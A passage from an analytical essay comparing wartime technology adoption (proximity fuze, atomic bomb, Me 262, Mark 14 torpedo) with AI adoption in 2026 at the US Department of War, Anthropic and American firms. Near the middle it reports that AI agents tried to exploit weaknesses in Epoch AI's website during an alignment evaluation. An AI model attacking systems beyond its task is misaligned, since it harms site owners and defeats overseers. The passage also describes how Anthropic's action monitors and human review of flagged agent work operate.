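| Use at scale | About 1944; 22 million made by 1945 | Not during the war | Never; 1,430 built, about 200 in combat units | December 1941, but reliable only from late 1943 |
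| Start of dependence | No clear date; gunners kept using time fuzes too | Not during the war | Never | By December 1941 |

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

The fuze and the American bomb programme both owed much to a new civilian agency. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution in Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to set up a National Defense Research Committee. A year later it became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering development and medical research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the agency grew from eight committee members to about 1,500 people. OSRD left the research to universities and companies, spending $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, the largest of them for the Radiation Laboratory.

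Ideas for weapons came from the armed services, Allied governments and the agency's own scientists. A specialist section worked each idea into a proposal with a budget and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve urgent requests immediately. In medical research, laboratories instead sent in their own proposals, and panels of outside researchers graded them.

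OSRD contracts paid contractors to research a problem and report by a set date, but did not require a finished device. Contractors chose their own methods. Contracts often ran for only six months, but OSRD renewed them if the work was going well. Most contractors started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

Patents caused more trouble because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. OSRD then offered most firms the right to patent what they invented, with the government keeping a free licence for military use. The government kept the patent rights where public money had paid for most of the staff and equipment, as in the radar programme.

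Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention that OSRD funded. They found that the spending led to clusters of technology firms around the country, with more new high-tech companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this partly to the advantages that inventors and firms gain from being near one another. Ten states received 90 percent of the money, and OSRD chose institutions that already had good people and equipment. Some of these places would probably have prospered anyway, which makes the exact size of the effect hard to establish. The finding is compatible with Field's conclusion that manufacturing gained little from the war, because knowledge of microwaves had many more peacetime uses than knowledge of how to assemble a B-24.

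People who call for crash programmes usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, think OSRD is a better model for some problems because it ran dozens of programmes at once. They also caution that OSRD mostly applied existing science. James Conant, Harvard's president and one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

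### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft shells rarely hit an aircraft directly, so gunners used fuzes that burst the shell after a set time. At 2,000 feet a second, a shell whose fuze is off by a tenth of a second bursts 200 feet from where it should. By one estimate from the start of the German raids on London in 1940, British guns fired 20,000 rounds for each aircraft they shot down.

A proximity fuze bursts a shell when it passes close to the target. The American version was a small radio in the shell's nose. It sent out a continuous signal, and the target aircraft reflected some of it. As the shell got closer, the reflected signal interfered more strongly with the outgoing one, until the interference was large enough to set off the charge.

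The principle was fairly simple, but the set had to survive being fired from a gun. In the University of Iowa's *The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University*, a physicist who worked on its valves recalls that they had to withstand about 20,000 times the force of gravity. At that acceleration, a one-ounce part presses on its mounting with a force of 1,250 pounds. The shell also spun about 200 times a second. Ordinary valves were glass tubes with fine wires inside, and ordinary batteries went flat in storage. The engineers developed tougher valves and a battery that stayed inactive until the shock of firing broke a glass capsule of acid inside it.

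The research committee gave the Carnegie Institution a contract on 17 August 1940, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships and weapons. The physicist Merle Tuve led the group, known as Section T. His staff fired components from guns, dug them up, looked at what had broken and changed the design. They did this for more than a year before they had a complete fuze that worked.

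In July 1941 the work on fuzes for bombs and rockets, which do not spin, went to the Bureau of Standards so that Tuve's Section T could concentrate on naval shells. According to earlyradiohistory.us, the Navy hired the Crosley Corporation, a radio manufacturer, that November to do research independently of Section T. Test firings of complete fuzes from pilot production began in January 1942. Only 52 percent worked, but the Navy thought that good enough to go ahead.

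The fuze could be useful even with a 48 percent failure rate, because a gun crew fires many shells a minute. In August 1942 the new cruiser *Cleveland* tested it against pilotless target aircraft over Chesapeake Bay. The results astonished the Navy's observers, according to Carnegie Science's *Developing proximity fuze*. NavWeaps also describes the trial.

The first 5,000 shells went to two aircraft carriers and the cruiser *Helena* in the South Pacific, and Defense Media Network notes that the crews received training before they used them. The *Helena* was the first to use the fuze in combat, and it brought down a Japanese bomber. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *January 1943* dates this to 5 January 1943, less than 29 months after the Carnegie contract.

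American factories had made about 22 million proximity fuzes by the end of the war. The price of each fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* repeats a claim that the programme used about a quarter of the country's electronics manufacturing capacity and three quarters of its capacity for moulding plastics. Even if those shares are too high, few countries could have spared the factories. Allied commanders kept the fuze out of land battles until December 1944 because they feared the Germans would find an unexploded shell and copy the fuze.

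### The atomic bomb

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Physicists soon realized that each split releases energy and more neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their estimate was too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But it meant that an aircraft could carry such a bomb, and it led Britain to start its bomb project.

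The American government was slower to act. Roosevelt appointed a uranium committee in 1939, but the leaders of the research programme disagreed about whether fission had any military use. Physicists they consulted from outside the field recommended a much stronger effort, but the budget still came to only a few hundred thousand dollars. Progress in Britain and the United States helped to change the leaders' minds. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to proceed. This was 33 months after Hahn and Strassmann's paper and 46 months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

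The main difficulty was producing the explosive material. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a factory has to separate atoms whose masses differ by little more than 1 percent. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. By May 1942 the scientists had five candidate methods, and nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale. Three separated uranium-235, using centrifuges, diffusion of a uranium gas through porous barriers, or magnets. The other two made plutonium in piles that used either graphite or heavy water.

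The programme's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before they had proved any of them. If each method had a 40 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). The real odds were less favourable because some problems could have caused several methods to fail at once. Trying the methods one after another would have been cheaper, but a single failure might have delayed the bomb by a year, and the Americans believed that Germany was probably working on one too.

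In December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction, in a pile that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. By spring 1943 the programme had given up centrifuges, and it soon gave up the heavy-water pile. On 1 May OSRD handed its contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. OSRD had spent $19 million on fission. The whole project cost nearly $2 billion, of which more than 90 percent went on factories and the material they produced. It employed almost 130,000 people at its peak.

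The surviving methods of enriching uranium turned out to work best together. The project added another method, thermal diffusion, which it had at first passed over but the Navy had continued to develop. In 1945 the thermal plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gas-diffusion plant enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The electromagnetic plant's magnets had needed thousands of tons of copper, which arms makers also wanted, so the Treasury had lent the project silver from its vaults instead.

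The bomb designers also had to change their plans in 1944, when they found that their simplest design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium from the new reactors. They switched to a design that crushed a plutonium core with explosives, and tested it in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August used the simpler design. It never had a full test, because uranium-235 was too scarce and the physicists trusted the mechanism. A plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

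The atomic bomb was first used in war 46 months after Roosevelt's decision, close to the forty months that Willow Run needed to reach its best output. Those 46 months are a better measure of adoption speed than the three weeks between the first working bomb and its use in war. That gap was the shortest of the four only because the factories had to be built before the prototype.

### The Me 262

Messerschmitt began designing the Me 262 in April 1939. The airframe was ready long before its engines, so it first flew in April 1941 with a piston engine in the nose. In March 1942 it flew with two BMW jet engines added. Both jets failed, and the pilot landed on the piston engine. On 18 July 1942 it flew on jet power alone, with two Junkers Jumo 004 engines, but it did not see combat until July 1944.

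Engine problems took up most of the two years in between. A jet engine's turbine blades spin at high speed in very hot gas, so they need alloys that stay strong in the heat. The best alloys contained metals such as nickel and cobalt, and Germany could not import enough of these during the war. Junkers had to redesign its engine to use much less of them. It made the combustion chambers from ordinary steel with an aluminium coating, and later made the blades hollow so that air could cool them. In 1943 vibration began to break the blades, and Junkers could not start full production until early 1944.

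The production engine typically lasted 10 to 25 hours, so an aircraft that flew for an hour a day would wear out at least four pairs in a hundred days. Junkers made about 8,000 of the engines, and a jet bomber needed them too. Pilots had to move the throttles slowly because a sudden change could stop an engine or set it on fire.

German factories built 1,430 Me 262s. American plants were then delivering that many military aircraft every week. Concentration-camp prisoners made many of the fuselages in tunnels at Gusen, in Austria. Only about 200 of the jets reached combat units, which were short of fuel, trained pilots and suitable airfields. In one of their largest attacks, on 18 March 1945, 37 jets met more than 1,200 American bombers and 600 escorting fighters. The jets shot down 12 bombers and a fighter, and three jets were lost. This was a good result for the German pilots, but the Americans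 lost only about 1 percent of their bombers.

After the war Adolf Galland, who had commanded Germany's fighter force, and Albert Speer, its armaments minister, blamed Hitler for wasting the Me 262 jet. Hitler saw it demonstrated in November 1943 and wanted it to carry bombs against an Allied invasion. In May 1944 he learned that the factories were building it as a fighter and ordered them to make it a bomber, but he relented that autumn.

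The order did take jets away from the fighter units during the summer, when they might have been most useful. But it came only months after Junkers had begun making engines in quantity, so it cannot explain the long delay before that. Both men also had reason to blame Hitler, who was dead, for the Luftwaffe's defeat. Hitler probably made the Me 262 less useful for a few months, but the engines would have kept it late and scarce whatever he decided.

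### The Mark 14 torpedo

The newer American submarines relied on the Mark 14 torpedo from the first day of the war. It cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy was reluctant to destroy one in a test. Its secret magnetic exploder was supposed to detonate the torpedo under a ship's keel, where there was no armour. ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter from the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, records only one destructive trial of the exploder before the war, against an old submarine in May 1926. It says the first shot sank the target, but WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* says there were two shots and one failed.

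The Navy never fired a production Mark 14 torpedo at a real target before the war, according to Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. In exercises the torpedoes carried dummy heads, and crews set them to pass under the target ship to avoid damage. These exercises could not show whether a torpedo ran too deep or would explode.

The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. Its depth control measured water pressure, which increases with depth, but the sensor sat on a part of the hull where the flow of water past the fast-moving torpedo lowered the pressure. The mechanism therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked depths with a recorder that sat in a similar spot and made almost the same error, so the two instruments agreed. Real warheads were also heavier than the dummy heads used in tests, which made the torpedo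 run deeper.

The magnetic exploder worked by detecting how a steel hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field. That disturbance varies with latitude, and Newport had done most of its tests in one place. In the Pacific the exploder often went off too early or not at all.

The third fault was in the contact exploder, a backup that was supposed to work when the torpedo struck a ship. It had been designed for slower torpedoes. The forces in a collision grow with the square of the speed, so the increase from 33.5 to 46.3 knots almost doubled them (46.3² ÷ 33.5² ≈ 1.9). The best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail, because a square hit bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, which a glancing hit often left straight.

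There had been warnings. In 1938 half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many came up covered in mud from the bottom, 90 feet down, but the bureau's investigator put more weight on signs of poor maintenance. In October 1941 Newport's tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep. According to Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League, nobody told the submarine commands at the time.

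On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains for such failures, and the Navy removed some of them from command. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Australia, had torpedoes fired into a net. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* reports that one set to run at 10 feet cut a hole at 25. The bureau rejected his method and ran new tests only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August it admitted that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. By the time of Lockwood's tests, submarines of the Pacific Fleet had already fired more than 800 torpedoes, at a cost of about $8 million. A peacetime trial of fifty would have cost $500,000.

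Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded early. Submarine crews estimated that this happened to about 10 percent of their shots, while the bureau estimated no more than 2 percent. In the summer of 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to switch off the magnetic device, as some captains had secretly been doing for months. Cox dates the order to 24 June, and the bureau's history dates it to 24 July.

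Without the magnetic device, the fault in the contact exploder became obvious. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The crew counted 12 hits, but only those from the first two salvos exploded. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had torpedoes fired at a cliff in Hawaii, and his staff found the bent pins. Lighter firing parts solved the problem. NavWeaps dates the fix to September 1943, and the bureau's history says torpedoes were almost uniformly good by January 1944.

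The bureau had some excuse. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes, while others in the same waters reported less than 10 percent. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope at night. Defense Media Network reports that submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and that their captains claimed 211 ships, of which Japanese records later confirmed 109. The captains' claims made the torpedo look almost twice as effective as it was. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* argues that the usual account of the bureau's failure needs substantial rewriting. Even so, the contradictory reports gave the bureau good reason to test a few torpedoes by firing them at a net, but it left that to Lockwood.

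Germany's navy had much the same three faults in its own torpedoes, and convicted four senior officers by court martial.

### One bureau, two secret fuzes

The Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for both the anti-aircraft proximity fuze and the Mark 14's magnetic exploder, which was also a kind of proximity fuze. Both were secret, but Tuve's group constantly destroyed its own anti-aircraft fuzes to find their faults, and the Navy trained crews before they used them. Newport, which had held a monopoly on American torpedoes since 1923, kept the exploder so secret that the fleet did not know of it until 1941 and nobody outside Newport could find its faults.

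Money explains part of the difference, since Newport designed its torpedo on Depression budgets and Tuve had wartime funds. But it does not explain the delay after Pearl Harbor, because the tests that settled the argument needed only a net and a cliff, both available in December 1941. Once at war, the Navy desperately needed a working torpedo, but the torpedo's designers were still judging the complaints. In 1943 the bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

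A second supplier, Westinghouse, also helped. In March 1942 the bureau asked the company to copy a captured German electric torpedo, and it delivered test models within four months. Submarines received the first of the new torpedoes in May 1943. In the last six months of the war, at least 65 percent of the torpedoes they fired were of this type.

Backing several methods at once can discourage companies from investing in any one of them. OSRD tried to synthesize penicillin while drug companies were growing it from mould. The mould method won, but some companies may have hesitated to build plants for it because a synthetic version could have made the plants worthless. Backing several methods helps only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Germany funded jet engine projects at both Junkers and BMW, but both engines needed heat-resistant metals that the country did not have.

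## AI adoption in 2026, with and without wartime orders

After the Mark 14 torpedo's failures, the US Navy required torpedo devices to pass tests close to battle conditions before it made them standard. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and listed testing rules among the possible obstacles. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The department's experience since then shows what wartime-style orders can do for AI adoption at one very large employer. AI companies and ordinary firms had no such orders, so their experience serves as a comparison.

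### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy, Hegseth directs the department to become an "AI-first" force. He wants staff to work out how they would have designed each procedure if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild it that way. Factory owners similarly made their largest gains from electric motors by rearranging their factories.

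The "wartime approach" is mainly about approvals. New military software normally needs a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it can run on a network. It also has to meet testing, contracting and data-sharing rules. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. In a speech about the strategy, reproduced by the US Air Force's Air University, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

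Most of the memorandum's instructions have a deadline.

| Time allowed | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 days | An office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Each service, command and agency names at least three more AI projects to speed up and hands over a catalogue of its data |
| 60 days | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
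| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" |
| Six months | Each of the seven main projects gives a first demonstration with its users |
| 30 days after public release | The forces can use the latest commercial models |

Each of the seven projects has a single leader, who reports progress every month. Three are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is about deterrence. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are for the department's ordinary office work. The department's press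 release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes the projects in almost the same words.

Hegseth accepts that speed carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "alignment", which could mean the alignment of AI systems or just agreement among offices. He still asks for testing through continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. Such experiments can show whether a tool is useful, but they are less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in rare conditions, as the torpedo's did.

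None of this is mobilization in the 1942 sense. The orders bind the department's own staff and reach companies only through contracts, which a company can decline. Hegseth also prefers competition among small teams to central planning, nearly the opposite of how the War Production Board allocated steel.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the most visible of the seven projects, gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. It opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, a month before the strategy, so the launch cannot be attributed to the strategy. Published user counts rose very quickly.

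| Reported | People | What officials were counting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| 31 August 2026 | 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | People who use AI almost every day |
| 24 September 2026 | more than 2 million | Users in one week |

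The first and third figures come from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, whom DefenseScoop (2026) quoted in June. James Mazol, a deputy under-secretary, also cites 80,000 but dates it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. If Mazol is right, the growth took much longer than six months.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported Mazol's statement that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used the platform. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number for a single week. Mazol may have been repeating an old figure, because Fortune (2026) had published the same 1.7 million three weeks earlier.

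The half million near-daily users, about one in six of the department's personnel, are the best measure of adoption. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described all 1.5 million users in June as daily users, which Mazol's later figure makes very unlikely.

The number of prompts also suggests light use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is about 44 per user, or fewer than two a week over the platform's first five and a half months. Many users joined late, so their weekly rate after gaining access was higher, but the average user was not doing most of their work with it.

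DefenseScoop reported in April that personnel had also created 100,000 AI agents. That total does not distinguish agents that process invoices every night from those built in a training session and never run again. In September the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said officials were still working out how to integrate agents and map the work they do. It is unlikely that many offices already relied on them.

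Neither count measures how often the answers are right or how many decisions people have handed over to AI. Users ask the platform for help with anything from job descriptions to reports for Congress. A supervisor who reads the draft still makes the decision, but if an agent sends an order and nobody looks at it until the goods arrive, the agent has in effect made the decision.

New models arrived more slowly than the 30-day target would lead one to expect. OpenAI announced the ChatGPT deployment on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June the company still expected a debut in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department announced ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August. This was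 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and 231 days after the January press release that had named Grok as one of the platform's models. Tucker (2026) mentions months of security testing in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

The comparison is a little unfair, because connecting a new supplier to a military network takes more work than updating a model already there. But even with a board that could waive the department's rules, the security work still had to be done, and that is probably a good thing.

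Computing power is another limit, and a waiver can't produce more chips. Stanley said it scared him that companies were putting AI into everything, because "we don't have the capacity". He wants the department to choose smaller models where they are good enough.

### Inside an AI company

Some of the fastest adoption has happened without any government order, in companies that build AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). A Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026), gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.

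The figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each category. None reached AL5.

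The 26 percent share can jump even when the underlying change is gradual, because a task counts only once the grader decides that Claude is leading it, and then it counts in full. More than 90 percent of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above. The grader was also Claude. The share is therefore a reasonable sign of the direction of change but a less reliable measure of how much human work is left.

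METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a partial outside check by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without that assistance, or three fifths of the actual pace.

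The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Even so, METR's finding is considerably stronger evidence than the 26 percent figure, because it concerns results and Anthropic did not write the conclusions.

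The volume of work may matter more for dependence than either number. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 21,000 that month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People examine the 50 or so with the highest priority, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Even if the company hired many more reviewers, machines would still do almost all the checking.

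### How good the work is

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A high rank on such an index is therefore not enough to show that a model can do an employee's job.

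These are the tasks of one research organization, and an office that processes forms may need far less judgement. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful, because an imperfect draft can save a great deal of time if a competent person corrects it. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since people there still supervise the work that Claude leads. But removing the supervisor is risky, especially in an office where nobody else would notice what the model left out.

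Grades for finished work don't show how an agent behaved while producing it. Four days earlier, Epoch had reported that AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in its website on three occasions in October, during another organization's alignment evaluation.

### Ordinary firms

The main official figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks a national sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, summarized by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In the data up to 9 August in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, more than a third of the largest firms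 used AI, compared with about a fifth of the smallest.

Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question changed in November 2025. It used to cover a firm's use of AI in "producing goods or services" and now covers "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old wording, the share had grown by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

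Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was close to that.

Workers report much more AI use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18 percent of firms used AI. Firm size explains some of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the firms using AI that winter accounted for 32 percent of employment. If the two surveys are comparable, then even if every employee of those firms used AI, at least 9 percent of workers were using it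 in workplaces that did not report any. Their employers may not know about this use, in which case they can't check it.

The 41 percent also makes GenAI.mil look less exceptional. About 57 percent of the department's personnel had used the platform by September 2026, but civilian workers had reached 41 percent ten months earlier without orders. Many soldiers and clerks would presumably have found a chatbot useful regardless of what Hegseth wrote. The department's clear contribution was to give three million people access to an approved tool within months, which thousands of separate firms could not have arranged so quickly.

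### The powers a government already has

The American government can use compulsion as well as contracts and persuasion. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War, the president can require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The revived Controlled Materials Plan of 1951 was based on this law. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

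A priority order could give the armed forces first access to computing power, which would help with Stanley's shortage but leave less for other customers. It is less clear whether an order could make a developer build a model it does not already offer, because the rules let a company refuse orders for things it does not normally supply. President Joe Biden used the act more modestly in 2023, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

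The government went further in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which officials would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

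The label seems fair for the companies concerned, since a firm that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat a request almost as an order. These actions all held AI back, however, and none made a bank or a hospital use it. Governments can stop a product within days, as the end of American car production showed, but getting people to use a new one takes training, equipment and changes to their work.

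### The four dates so far

| | Military offices | Anthropic's AI research | American firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | Before 2025 | Before February 2026 | Before late 2023 |
| First operational use | By December 2025 | By February 2026 | By late 2023 |
| Use at scale | Mid-2026 for chat tools; unclear for agents | By August 2026 | Not yet; about a fifth of firms |
| Start of dependence | Not established | Probably by August 2026, at the present pace of work | Unknown; the survey does not ask |

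The early dates are upper limits, because the available figures begin after people had started using the technology. The military counts here as having reached use at scale by June because about half its workforce had tried GenAI.mil by then. If the standard were near-daily use, the department would not have met it in September.

Anthropic's dependence is the most debatable entry. Its researchers could presumably go back to working without Claude, and METR's estimate implies that they would still be slightly faster than before the acceleration. But they could not keep up their present pace or check a billion decisions a month by hand. The wartime armed forces developed the same kind of dependence when they had too much work for the old method.

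Withdrawing a technology is the most direct test of how much its users depend on it, but the withdrawal in June was too limited to show much. Anthropic's customers lost two models for less than three weeks and could switch to others. Their experience would show how much they relied on one supplier, but not whether they could have managed without AI.

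## What the fast cases had in common

Wartime governments took from three weeks to more than three and a half years to bring a new device or procedure into wide use, and some never did. The table compares the main cases and adds penicillin, which the United States turned from a laboratory sample into a common medicine during the war.

| Case | Working prototype | First operational use | Use at scale | What existed beforehand | Main bottleneck | After 1945 |
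|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-24s at Willow Run | Before April 1941 | September 1942 | August 1944 | Consolidated's design; car-making methods | Tooling, labour, design changes | Little; production ended |
| Chain Home radar | July 1935 | September 1938 | April 1939 | Radio science; older control rooms | Handling the reports | Radar, military and civil |
| Centimetric radar | February 1940 | 1941 | About 1943 | Trained radar users | Manufacturing capacity | Microwave technology |
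| Operations research | August 1938 | September 1939 | January 1942 | Combat records; trained scientists | Persuading commanders | Smaller military sections; use in industry |
| Bombe | May 1940 | August 1940 | No clear date | The Polish *bomba* | German changes to Enigma | Methods stayed secret |
| Colossus | January 1944 | February 1944 | End of 1944 | Telephone equipment with valves | Engineers' time | Two machines, in secret |
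| ENIAC | Autumn 1945 | December 1945 | Never | Valve electronics | Construction, then programming | Electronic computing |
| Controlled Materials Plan | The British system | April 1943 | July 1943 | Priority ratings; British practice | Experienced staff | Revived in 1951 |
| Wage withholding | January 1943 (Victory Tax) | July 1943 | July 1943 | Social Security deductions | Agreement in Congress | Permanent |
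| Penicillin | 1939 | By 1943 | Mid-1944 | Fleming's discovery, published in 1929 | Growing enough mould | Standard medicine |
| Proximity fuze | January 1942 | January 1943 | About 1944 | Radio science | Tough valves and batteries | The laboratory that developed it |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 | Not during the war | The discovery of fission | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Nuclear weapons and power |
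| Me 262 | July 1942 | July 1944 | Never | Experimental jet engines | Heat-resistant metals | Captured jets for study |
| Mark 14 torpedo | 1926 (exploder) | December 1941 | December 1941; reliable from late 1943 | A peacetime design | Lack of realistic tests | The corrected torpedo |

The next table measures lead times from the decision to go ahead. It leaves out operations research, centimetric radar and the Mark 14 because they have no single clear starting decision.

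| Case | Decision or start of work | Months to first use | Months to use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage withholding | June 1943 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Controlled Materials Plan | November 1942 | 5 | 8 |
| Bombe | September 1939 | 11 | No clear date |
| Colossus | February 1943 | 12 | 22 |
| Penicillin in the United States | 1941 | About 24 | About 36 |
| Willow Run | April 1941 | 17 | 40 |
| Proximity fuze | August 1940 | 29 | 41 or more |
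| Chain Home | September 1935 | 36 | 43 |
| ENIAC | June 1943 | 30 | Never |
| Atomic bomb | October 1941 | 46 | Not during the war |
| Me 262 | April 1939 | 63 | Never |

New paperwork took months, and a machine for a few expert users took about a year to reach them. Projects that needed new factories or a chain of stations took three to four years to reach full scale. The Chain Home radar network, which Britain built in peacetime, took only three months longer than the Willow Run bomber plant. The comparison is rough, since "scale" means 29 stations for Chain Home and 428 bombers a month for Willow Run.

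### Seven possible explanations

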